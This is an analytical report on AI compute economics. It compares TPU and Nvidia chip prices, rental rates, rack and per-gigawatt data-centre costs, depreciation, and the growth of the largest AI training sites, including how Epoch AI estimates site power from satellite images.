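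SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon pays about $4,000 for each Trainium2, which has about two-thirds of the H100's peak performance. By Epoch AI's method, that works out to 4.4 times the H100's performance per dollar.

The v6e's low price partly reflects its small memory of 32 GB. Ironwood has 160 GB more, which would cost about $2,400 at $15 per gigabyte, or $6,000 once Broadcom adds its margin. That would explain about three-quarters of the price difference between the two TPUs.

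Low margins also influenced how Google designed its earlier chips. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *TPUv5e*, argue that Nvidia's customers pay so much for each chip that it makes sense to run it at high power for maximum speed. Google pays less per chip, so power, networking and the rest of the system make up a larger share of its costs, and it chose smaller chips that drew less power. Ironwood, which draws about 1 kW, is much closer to Nvidia's approach.

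### What outside customers pay

Developers that rent TPUs from Google pay Google's margin too. The next table compares rental rates in August and September 2026. The rates for GPUs and older TPUs come from Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*. The Ironwood rates come from *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good*, a guide by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises buyers. With Flex-start, customers wait in a queue until chips are free. Calendar mode reserves chips for fixed dates, which suits a planned training run better.

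| Chip | Flex-start, per chip-hour | Calendar mode, per chip-hour | BF16 per purchase dollar (H100 = 1) | BF16 per Flex-start dollar (H100 = 1) | BF16 per Calendar dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.79 | $5.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | $8.06 | $11.28 | 1.8 (GB200) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| TPU v5e | $0.60 | $0.84 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| TPU v5p | $2.10 | $2.94 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| TPU v6e | $1.35 | $1.89 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
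| Ironwood | $6.00 | $8.40 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Ironwood's advantage over the H100 in compute per dollar shrinks from fivefold at purchase prices to 1.4-fold for reserved chips. The v6e keeps a larger lead in BF16, but it runs FP8 no faster than BF16. For FP8 training, its lead is 1.6-fold with Flex-start and 1.3-fold in Calendar mode, both slightly smaller than Ironwood's.

The v6e's rental prices are close to what The Next Platform predicted in 2024, before Google announced them. It expected the chip to rent for slightly more than twice as much as the v5e and to offer 2.3 times the performance per dollar. The v6e now rents for 2.25 times as much and offers 2.1 times the performance per dollar.

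Large customers pay much less than list price. Redress Compliance cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic pays about $1.60 per hour for an Ironwood chip, whereas Google's list rates are $12.00 on demand and $5.40 with a three-year commitment. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Google's own total cost of ownership at $1.03 per chip-hour. The ratio between the paper's figures for Ironwood's inference performance per dollar at Google's cost and at an outside buyer's cost implies that the outside buyer's cost is about $1.21 per chip-hour.

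The cost of a training run can vary eightfold depending on the price per chip-hour. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilisation would take about 150 million Ironwood chip-hours.

| Who uses the chips | Cost per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $1.03 | $155 million |
| A large company that buys the hardware | about $1.21 | $180 million |
| Anthropic, renting (estimate) | $1.60 | $240 million |
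| A customer with a three-year commitment | $5.40 | $810 million |
| A customer using Calendar mode | $8.40 | $1.26 billion |

The same run would cost about $330 million on GB300s, at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.36 per hour for a company that owns them. A large buyer of Ironwood hardware could therefore save almost half if it reaches the same utilisation. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Google itself puts Ironwood's total cost of ownership about 44% below that of a GB200 server.

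Until recently, nobody outside Google could own a TPU. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported in July that Google had begun to build a business selling the chips. Anthropic is the largest known buyer. Ibarra and colleagues write that it committed to buying about 400,000 TPUs and renting another 600,000, mainly for training. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) also lists Oracle, OpenAI and Meta as TPU customers.

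The online book *The Fab visualizations* puts Anthropic's 400,000 chips at $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each. The source is weak, but its figure gives a rough idea of the price outside Google. At $25,000, Ironwood would offer 2.4 times the H100's performance per dollar, about half the ratio at Google's price. This understates Ironwood's advantage, because the $25,000 includes a share of the rack's cost and the H100's $26,000 doesn't. Even at $25,000, Ironwood would offer about 1.4 times as much BF16 performance per dollar as a GB200.

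Google's TPU sales to outside customers could soon affect the price statistics. 정 (2026), in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*, reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of $84 billion in direct TPU sales in 2027, more than buyers spent on all the chips in Epoch AI's data in any quarter of 2025. According to *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI plans to use the average price paid by all TPU customers once outside sales count. The same chip's measured performance per dollar would then fall, even though neither Google nor its customers would be paying more.

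## What does a rack cost, and what does a gigawatt cost?

Patel and Nishball estimated in August 2025 that a large cloud company pays about $190,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server and $3.1 million for a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs. Storage, external networking and other equipment bring the totals to $250,000 and $3.9 million, or about $31,000 and $54,000 per GPU. Depending on the type of buyer, the total cost per GPU is 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for a GB200 as for an H100, excluding the building.

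Racks have become much more expensive since then. The next table leaves out most of the equipment outside the rack. The last two columns show peak speed divided by price, in billions of FLOP/s per dollar.

| System | Chips | Price | Price per chip | BF16 per dollar | FP8 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | $190,000 | $23,800 | 42 | 83 |
| GB200 rack | 72 | $3.1 million | $43,100 | 58 | 116 |
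| GB300 rack | 72 | $4.0–5.0 million | $56,000–69,000 | 36–45 | 72–90 |
| Rubin rack | 72 | $7.8–9.1 million | $108,000–126,000 | 32–37 | 138–162 |
| Rubin Ultra rack | 144 | $21 million | $146,000 | not given | 238 |
| Ironwood rack | 64 | $1.6 million | $25,000 | 92 | 185 |

The lower GB300 and Rubin prices are Morgan Stanley estimates for the largest cloud companies, which Tom's Hardware reported. The higher GB300 price comes from Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), which reviewed purchase orders from a smaller buyer. The higher Rubin price is a June 2026 estimate by the research firm Bernstein, reported by 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*

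The last two rows are less certain. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives an analyst's estimate for a rack that Nvidia doesn't yet sell, and the table assumes the rack has the 144 packages on Nvidia's 2025 roadmap. The Ironwood row uses the weakly sourced figure of $25,000 per chip for Anthropic's finished racks.

The H100 row also conflicts with Epoch AI's chip prices. In that row, a whole server costs $23,800 per GPU, which is less than the $26,000 Epoch AI gives for the chip alone in 2025. Epoch AI's range extends down to $22,000, so the largest buyers may have paid less than average.

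A dollar spent on a Rubin rack buys less peak BF16 performance than a dollar spent on a GB200 rack or even an H100 server, but more peak FP8 performance than either.

Rubin's GPUs account for only part of the rack's higher price. Morgan Stanley and Bernstein both estimate that each GPU costs $55,000. At that price, the bare chip offers more BF16 performance per dollar than the GB200's, since the two would be equal at roughly $60,000. The 72 GPUs in a rack cost just under $4 million, or 44% of Bernstein's rack price, while GPU modules made up about two-thirds of the rack price in Data Gravity's GB300 orders.

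Bernstein puts the memory and storage in a Rubin rack at $3.2 million, compared with about $2 million at historical prices. That difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between $7.8 million and $9.1 million. Bernstein expects the price of HBM to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to $53 by the time Rubin ships in volume in 2027. Its total may count some memory twice, because it lists HBM separately from the $55,000 GPU, although Nvidia sells the two as one package.

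Prices will probably rise further. NVIDIA said on its August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that memory costs had risen more than it expected and that price increases would take effect in early 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also links the revised pricing to rising costs. At Bernstein's price, Rubin's first $20 billion in sales would be about 2,200 racks.

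### What an hour of each chip costs

Total cost of ownership accounts for a rack's electricity, its building and how many years it can be used, as well as its price. For an operator that owns the hardware, Ibarra and colleagues put this cost in July 2026 at $1.84 per chip-hour for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin.

Dividing by the work a chip could do in an hour shows whether compute has become cheaper:

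cost per FLOP = cost per chip-hour ÷ (peak FLOP/s × 3,600)

The results below are in cents per 10^18 FLOP at peak speed. The H100's hourly cost comes from Patel and Nishball's 2025 benchmark. Ironwood's hourly cost is SemiAnalysis's estimate of Google's own cost.

| Chip | Cost per chip-hour | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.42 | 40 | 20 |
| GB200 | $1.84 | 20 | 10 |
| GB300 | $2.36 | 26 | 13 |
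| Rubin | $3.57 | 25 | 5.7 |
| Ironwood | $1.03 | 12 | 6.2 |

An FP8 operation costs 44% less on Rubin than on the GB200, but a BF16 operation costs 21% more. Both cost more on the GB300 than on the GB200. Google's cost per FP8 operation on Ironwood is within 10% of Rubin's, and its cost per BF16 operation is half of Rubin's.

The cost of a BF16 operation may have fallen by less than 49% from the H100 to the GB200. Patel and Nishball's 2025 ratio of 1.6 between the two chips' hourly costs would put the GB200 at about $2.27 per hour, and the fall at 37%. The later figure of $1.84, which gives the 49% fall, could reflect lower prices or different assumptions about the buyer.

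Peak speeds also overstate Rubin's advantage. It costs 1.5 times as much per hour as a GB300, so it saves money only if it trains more than 1.5 times as fast. In MLPerf, it trains DeepSeek-V3 twice as fast, which makes training 24% cheaper. It trains two of the smaller language models 1.6 times as fast, which saves 5%. In reinforcement learning, it is 1.4 times as fast, so the same work costs 8% more.

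At the DeepSeek-V3 speeds, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8 would cost about $200 million on GB300s and $150 million on Rubin. That excludes failed runs, experiments and staff.

### Building a gigawatt

At an efficient site, a GB200 rack needs about 180 kW of facility power. One gigawatt can therefore supply about 5,500 racks, or 400,000 GPUs. Vladimir Nesov's *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) gives the same numbers.

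The table builds the cost of such a site from these racks and compares it with Bernstein's estimate for Rubin.

| Billions of dollars per GW of facility power | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 17 (5,500 at $3.1 million) | 32 (3,557 at $9.1 million) |
| Outside networking, storage and other IT equipment | 4 | partly included in the racks |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment and land | 10–15 | 15 |
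| Total | 31–36 | 47 |

Nesov's range of $10–15 billion for buildings and equipment is mostly consistent with other sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction of a 400 MW site in the United States at about $4 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein uses $15 billion, including mechanical and electrical equipment.

Epoch AI estimates a cost of $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $10 billion per gigawatt of facility power at an efficient site. Most of this is for the building, with a premium of 7–10% for liquid cooling. The rest is for substations, land and fibre cables. Epoch AI assumes that all electricity comes from the grid, so a site that builds its own power plant would probably cost more.

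Nesov puts servers, networking and labour at $30–35 billion per gigawatt, much more than the hardware figure in the table. At Patel and Nishball's all-in price of $3.9 million per rack, 5,500 racks cost $21.5 billion, which leaves $9–14 billion unexplained.

The racks account for little of that difference. Nesov puts the Nvidia servers at about $20 billion, or $3.6 million each, which is $3 billion more than they would cost at Patel and Nishball's price. The rest comes from networking, labour and other items. Nesov puts these at $10–15 billion, while the table has $4.4 billion for networking, storage and other items. He gives no further breakdown. Installation labour could explain some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to cost half as much as the racks.

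The type of buyer and the chip generation matter more. Patel and Nishball's price is for a large cloud company buying GB200s. Data Gravity estimates that a smaller buyer pays $5.7 million for a GB300 rack, including delivery, installation and network connection. At that price, 5,500 racks would cost $31 billion, which is within Nesov's range. His figure therefore seems too high for a large cloud company's GB200 site but plausible for a smaller company's GB300 site.

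Two independent estimates of whole sites also support the lower total for the GB200. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein put a GB200 site at $35 billion per gigawatt, with $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure per rack. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the total closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

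### Why published figures run from $10 billion to $60 billion

Some published figures differ only because a gigawatt is measured differently. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's cost model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for IT hardware and $12 billion for everything else. The two estimates are almost the same, because IT power is about 1.14 times server power.

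Facility power exceeds IT power by 20–50% at the sites in Epoch AI's database. A data centre that costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power therefore costs $25–32 billion per gigawatt of facility power. A figure such as "$40 billion per gigawatt" can be off by half in either direction if it is unclear which level of power it refers to.

Suppliers often quote only the share of spending that they could earn. Bernstein reports that Broadcom and AMD put theirs at roughly $15–20 billion per gigawatt. NVIDIA says its own share has grown from $18 billion per gigawatt with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. The Rubin figure includes CPUs, several kinds of networking and the Groq 3 LPX, a separate accelerator for fast inference. A buyer building a training site may not need all of these, which could explain why Bernstein's figure for Rubin racks is only $32 billion.

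Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the August 2026 call that the cost of a whole gigawatt data centre had risen from about $30 billion five years earlier to $60 billion. The $60 billion figure is $13 billion more than Bernstein's estimate for Rubin. Nvidia had already given a range of $50–60 billion a year before the call, when Blackwell was its newest product, and Bernstein thought then that the company was looking ahead to later generations.

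An AI company might report the same gigawatt as $10 billion of annual spending or as a $60 billion deal covering several years. Nesov estimates that a gigawatt costs $9–11 billion a year to provide. A cloud company that buys chips for a customer wants a commitment for the chips' whole life, usually about five years, so the contract comes to $55–65 billion, including the cloud company's profit.

Rental prices can be higher still. Huang has said that a gigawatt is worth $40 billion a year. Builders' disclosures show that price only for deals of three to six months, according to *Adding It Up* (Collins, 2026). Customers with contracts of five years or more pay about $10–20 billion a year per gigawatt.

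| Figure for 1 GW | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | Construction alone (ChinaTalk), or one year of compute (Nesov) |
| $15–20 billion | Sales opportunity for Broadcom or AMD |
| About $30 billion | Whole site, per GW of facility power (Epoch AI) |
| $35 billion | Whole GB200 site in 2025 (Bernstein) |
| $38 billion | Whole GB200 site, per GW of IT power (Epoch AI) |
| $40 billion | Nvidia's sales opportunity at a Rubin site |
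| $40 billion a year | Short-term rental |
| $44 billion | Whole site, per GW of server power (Epoch AI) |
| $47 billion | Whole Rubin site (Bernstein) |
| $60 billion | Whole site (Huang), or a five-year contract (Nesov) |

Estimates of the cost per gigawatt also depend on when they were made. Bernstein's estimate for Blackwell rose from $35 billion in autumn 2025 to $40.5 billion in June 2026. Both estimates imply about 5,930 racks and $15 billion of infrastructure per gigawatt, so the whole increase came from the racks. The implied price per rack rose from $3.4 million to $4.3 million, perhaps because memory became more expensive or GB300s made up a larger share.

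### What a gigawatt costs per year

Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings do, so a yearly cost needs a separate lifetime for each. Epoch AI multiplies each purchase by a capital recovery factor, which spreads the price over the equipment's life and adds a return for investors:

capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here, r is the yearly return and n is the life in years. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking, which is what a five-year life and a 6.4% return would give. It uses 0.13 for the facility. For 1 GW of IT power, the yearly cost is then roughly:

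- $6.2 billion for servers and networking
- $1.6 billion for the facility
- $0.6 billion for electricity
- $0.1 billion for maintenance, staff, taxes and water

The total is $8.5 billion. For electricity, Epoch AI assumes that the site uses 71% of its capacity on average and pays 8.3 cents per kWh. Bernstein's figure of $1.3 billion corresponds to full load at 15 cents per kWh. Nesov allows $2–2.5 billion for all operating costs, which looks high next to both estimates.

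How long the chips last affects the annual cost much more than the price of electricity does. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if IT equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Data Gravity's figures for a GB300 rack show the same effect per chip-hour. The table spreads the $5.7 million purchase evenly over the rack's life and adds $318,000 a year for a rented facility with power. It leaves out investors' returns.

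| Life of the rack | Cost per available chip-hour | Compared with five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.51 | +52% |
| 4 years | $2.76 | +20% |
| 5 years | $2.31 | |
| 6 years | $2.01 | −13% |
| 7 years | $1.79 | −22% |

The five-year figure is close to Ibarra and colleagues' $2.36, although the two calculations use different prices and methods. If customers use the chips only 60% of the time, Data Gravity's cost per useful hour rises from $2.31 to $3.84.

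Microsoft, Google and Oracle depreciate AI servers over four to six years, Amazon over four to five and the cloud company CoreWeave over six, according to Data Gravity. Depreciation is an accounting estimate of how quickly equipment loses its value. Assuming a longer life lowers the costs a company reports each year but doesn't change how much cash it has spent.

A GPU may keep working long past its third year but earn much less, since rental prices fall when faster chips arrive. How fast they fall depends on supply. Bernstein reports that operators keep old GPUs running as long as they can while compute is scarce, but may have to retire them if they can't get more power for new ones.

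For Rubin, Bernstein depreciates the whole $47.3 billion over six years, or $7.9 billion a year. Six years is too short for the buildings and possibly too long for the chips, but the two errors roughly cancel out. With five years for the racks and Nesov's 10 to 15 years for the infrastructure, yearly depreciation would be $7.5–8.0 billion. With three years for the racks, it would be nearly $12 billion.

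### More money per gigawatt, and usually more work

Each new generation of rack has cost more per watt. An H100 server costs about $19,000 per kilowatt of its own power, and a GB200 rack about $24,000. A Rubin rack costs $35,000 to $41,000 per kilowatt at its rated power of 220 kW. A site with a fixed power supply therefore costs more to fill with each generation, even though it holds fewer chips.

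At Patel and Nishball's all-in prices, IT hardware cost about $21.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power with Hopper and $25.9 billion with Blackwell, a 20% increase for 75% more peak speed.

The step to Rubin depends on the number format. Bernstein's estimates, as 卜 reports them, show compute per gigawatt more than doubling and compute per dollar rising by 79%. The article labels the speeds as FP8 in one place and sparse FP16 in another. They actually match the dense FP4 peaks on Nvidia's specifications, at 720 quadrillion FLOP/s per Blackwell rack and 2,520 quadrillion per Rubin rack. Using the correct peaks for the formats in which developers usually train gives a different result for BF16:

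| Per GW of facility power | Blackwell | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 5,930 | 3,557 | −40% |
| Capital cost | $40.5 billion | $47.3 billion | +17% |
| Peak in BF16 (10^18 FLOP/s) | 1,070 | 1,020 | −4% |
| Peak in FP8 (10^18 FLOP/s) | 2,130 | 4,480 | +110% |
| BF16 peak per dollar | | | −18% |
| FP8 peak per dollar | | | +80% |

A gigawatt of Rubin costs 17% more than a gigawatt of Blackwell and provides about twice the peak compute in FP8, but slightly less in BF16. At these prices, a developer that trains in BF16 would do better to keep buying Blackwell racks.

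Power equipment and buildings outlast several generations of chips, so upgrading a site is cheaper than building a new one. Replacing the racks in a 1 GW Blackwell site with Rubin racks would double its FP8 peak for about $32 billion, plus the cost of any changes to cooling and wiring. Building a second Blackwell site would also double the peak, but it would cost $40.5 billion and need another gigawatt of power.

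## How large have training sites become?

In March 2025, the largest known AI site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI had installed 200,000 H100s and H200s. In late November 2026, it was Colossus 2, in the same city, with peak performance equal to that of nearly 1.5 million H100s. Two datasets show how fast sites have grown, one covering 2019 to early 2025 and the other starting in 2024.

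### Growth from 2019 to early 2025

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems from this period. They found the systems through automated Google searches and existing lists such as the Top500 supercomputer ranking, then looked up each system's chips, owner and location by hand. They included a system if it was on one campus, used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

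The growth rates are fitted to 57 of these systems, which ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The last column extends the trends to June 2030. The performance-per-chip figures in the last two columns are calculated from the other rows.

| | Growth per year | 90% interval | Colossus, March 2025 | June 2030, if trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | × 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
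| Number of chips | × 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Performance per chip | × 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Hardware cost | × 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Facility power | × 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 | 300 MW | 9 GW |

More chips and better chips contributed equally to the growth in performance. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is consistent with its long-run growth of 32% a year.

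The narrow intervals reflect only the scatter among the systems in the dataset, which holds 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. The dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's and few of Google's TPUs. Coverage is better for the largest training runs, which matter most here. The dataset includes about half of the systems used for the top 25.

The result also depends on tracking the ten fastest systems instead of only the fastest. The leading system of early 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s and was far above the later trend. Six years later, Colossus was a little over 50 times as fast, so the record grew by a factor of only about 1.9 a year. But Summit was a government machine for many kinds of science, so the top-ten trend is probably the better guide to what AI companies build.

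Company-owned systems grew faster than the rest. The computing performance of the largest ones, measured in each chip's fastest number format from 8 to 32 bits, grew about 3.0 times a year. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grew 4.2 times a year, which matches the measured growth for the largest models between 2018 and 2024.

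The extrapolation to 2030 implies about $100,000 of hardware per chip. Estimates for a Rubin rack already come to $108,000–126,000 per chip, and each chip has only 40% of the 16-bit speed that the extrapolation requires. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be harder to supply than chips or money.

### Records since 2024

Epoch AI tracks the largest single site, measured by peak 8-bit performance. The record was about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the original Colossus (now Colossus 1) in September 2024. It reached 300,000 at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, in June 2025, and 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in Ohio in May 2026. A line fitted to ten such records grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months.

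The trend is fitted to only ten data points, and each one is an estimate. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, 90% of the fitted growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The fit dates from June 2026, so later data can test it. Extended to late November, the trend line gives about 1.43 million H100-equivalents, close to the current estimate of 1.475 million for Colossus 2. In June, Epoch AI expected the record to drop below the line and stay near 1.1 million until the second half of 2027, but Colossus 2 expanded sooner.

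The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Compute per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues found for the earlier period.

Most of the gap between 2.5 and 3.3 times a year comes from how the two studies measure performance, rather than from faster growth. The closest match to Epoch AI's 8-bit measure is the rate for company systems, 3.0 times a year, which is well inside the range of 2.3 to 5.1.

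Epoch AI's ranking in late November 2026 had these five sites at the top:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
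| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 has 1.7 times the combined compute of all the US systems that Pilz and colleagues had found by March 2025. It also exceeds their trends, which, extended from Colossus 1, would give about 450,000 chips and 1 GW of facility power in late 2026. Colossus 2 has roughly 580,000 chips, estimated from its total performance, and needs 1.5 to 1.7 GW.

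### Sites planned for 2028

The next table ranks sites by the IT power they should have when complete, as listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The compute figures come from other Epoch AI pages, and the Hyperion figure dates from June.

| Site | Company | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 | not given | 2028 |
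| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 | 1.7 million | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,750 | not given | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 | 3.7 million | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,531 | 1.8 million | 2027 |

An efficient site with 2,263 MW of IT power needs about 2.7 GW of facility power. The extrapolation to 9 GW in June 2030 gives 2.25 GW in June 2028, so Microsoft's plan would keep power growth slightly ahead of that trend. However, Microsoft paused work on the second phase in Wisconsin in January 2025, and Epoch AI considers delays to planned sites more likely than early completion.

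The June forecast also included a site built by the data-centre company QTS in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that would reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. If this site and Hyperion are completed on time, the compute record would return to its trend of doubling every seven months.

### From satellite images to megawatts

Companies rarely publish the power or chip count of a site. But nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the size of its cooling equipment indicates how much computing it can support. Epoch AI's analysts buy satellite images, identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the capacity of each unit:

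IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. Their total cooling capacity is 210.5 MW by the model's estimate. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW under standard conversions.

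Permits are a second source. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally has to tell the local authority how many it will install and how powerful they are. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that.

Images also help show when a building starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports coloured blurs on the cooling-tower fans at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, a sign that the fans were turning, and condensed vapour above the towers.

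A known chip count is better evidence than any of these. SpaceX disclosed such a count for Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the filing's first cluster, about 110,000 GB200 GPUs drawing 210 MW, to October 2025. A September 2025 image showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. Adding 14% to the 210 MW for equipment outside the servers gives 239 MW of IT power.

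Most sites have no such disclosure, so Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier and calculates the number of chips from the site's power. Errors in the power estimate carry over into the compute estimate, and a wrong guess about the chip type adds further error.

In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two. Its results were between 77% and 118% of the other values Epoch AI had for comparison, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In one larger error, the model first gave 1.5 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers.

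New Carlisle is harder to assess than most sites because Amazon cools its buildings with outside air, so satellite images show no large cooling units. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on permits, chip efficiency and a rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is finished. Chip figures from Amazon and SemiAnalysis support the result. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings that Epoch AI then counted as operational. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* expected just under a million chips in Amazon's largest campus, presumably this one, and Epoch AI's compute estimate for the first 16 buildings implies slightly more than a million.

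Trackers can still disagree on the ranking. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily settle such differences because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately and Epoch AI's published method lacks detail on how to read satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

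### More power, less compute

On 6 November 2026, before the latest expansion of Colossus 2, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first in power, with 1,037 MW compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2. That lead was far smaller than the likely error. Colossus 2 led in compute by a wider margin, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle.

The difference arises because SpaceXAI filled Colossus 2 with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while New Carlisle mostly has Trainium2, an older Amazon chip with about two-thirds of an H100's peak performance. The table compares these sites with four others, using figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Google Omaha* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, and from the Horinger page.

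| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e and Ironwood | 840 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 810 |
| New Carlisle | Mostly Amazon Trainium2 | 790 |
| Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 560 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 480 |

These ratios are only partly measurements. Where Epoch AI calculated compute from power, the ratio just reflects the chip's specifications. But the disclosed chip counts at Colossus 2 give about the same ratio as the specifications of a GB200 rack, about 1,210 H100-equivalents per MW. The ratio for H100s alone is 690 per MW. Colossus 1 falls between the two because it also has some Blackwell GPUs.

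If New Carlisle had as many H100-equivalents per MW as Colossus 2, it would hold 1.2 million. Amazon is already raising the site's ratio. Epoch AI estimates that the two newest buildings add about 1,040 H100-equivalents per MW, the same as the 14 buildings planned for 2028 with Trainium3, so the estimate appears to assume that the two newest buildings also use Trainium3. Hyperion's planned ratio is more than twice that, so it could have twice New Carlisle's compute in 2028 with 15% less power.

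An owner can also raise a site's ratio by replacing chips. Epoch AI expects Omaha to grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, while its IT power rises only from 237 to 395 MW. With Ironwood chips, the extra 158 MW would add about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI must therefore be assuming that new chips will be much more efficient than Ironwood, that old chips will be replaced, or both.

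### Horinger

Huawei's Horinger site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. It runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, which Chinese data centres use partly because US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best products.

Colossus 2 has 18 times as much compute as Horinger. It has 7.3 times the power and gets 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt, so the size of the site accounts for more of the gap than the chips do. With Blackwell GPUs and the same power supply, Horinger would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents and still be far from the top five. Bayin Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, is currently larger than Horinger, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents.

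ChinaTalk calculates that a 400 MW site filled with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems would do about half as much training work as one filled with GB200 racks, slightly more than the 41–47% that the ratios in the table suggest. The site could hold 2,154 GB200 racks but only 520 CloudMatrix systems, which draw about 600 kW each. ChinaTalk assumes that memory bandwidth limits both systems, and a CloudMatrix has about twice as much as a GB200 rack.

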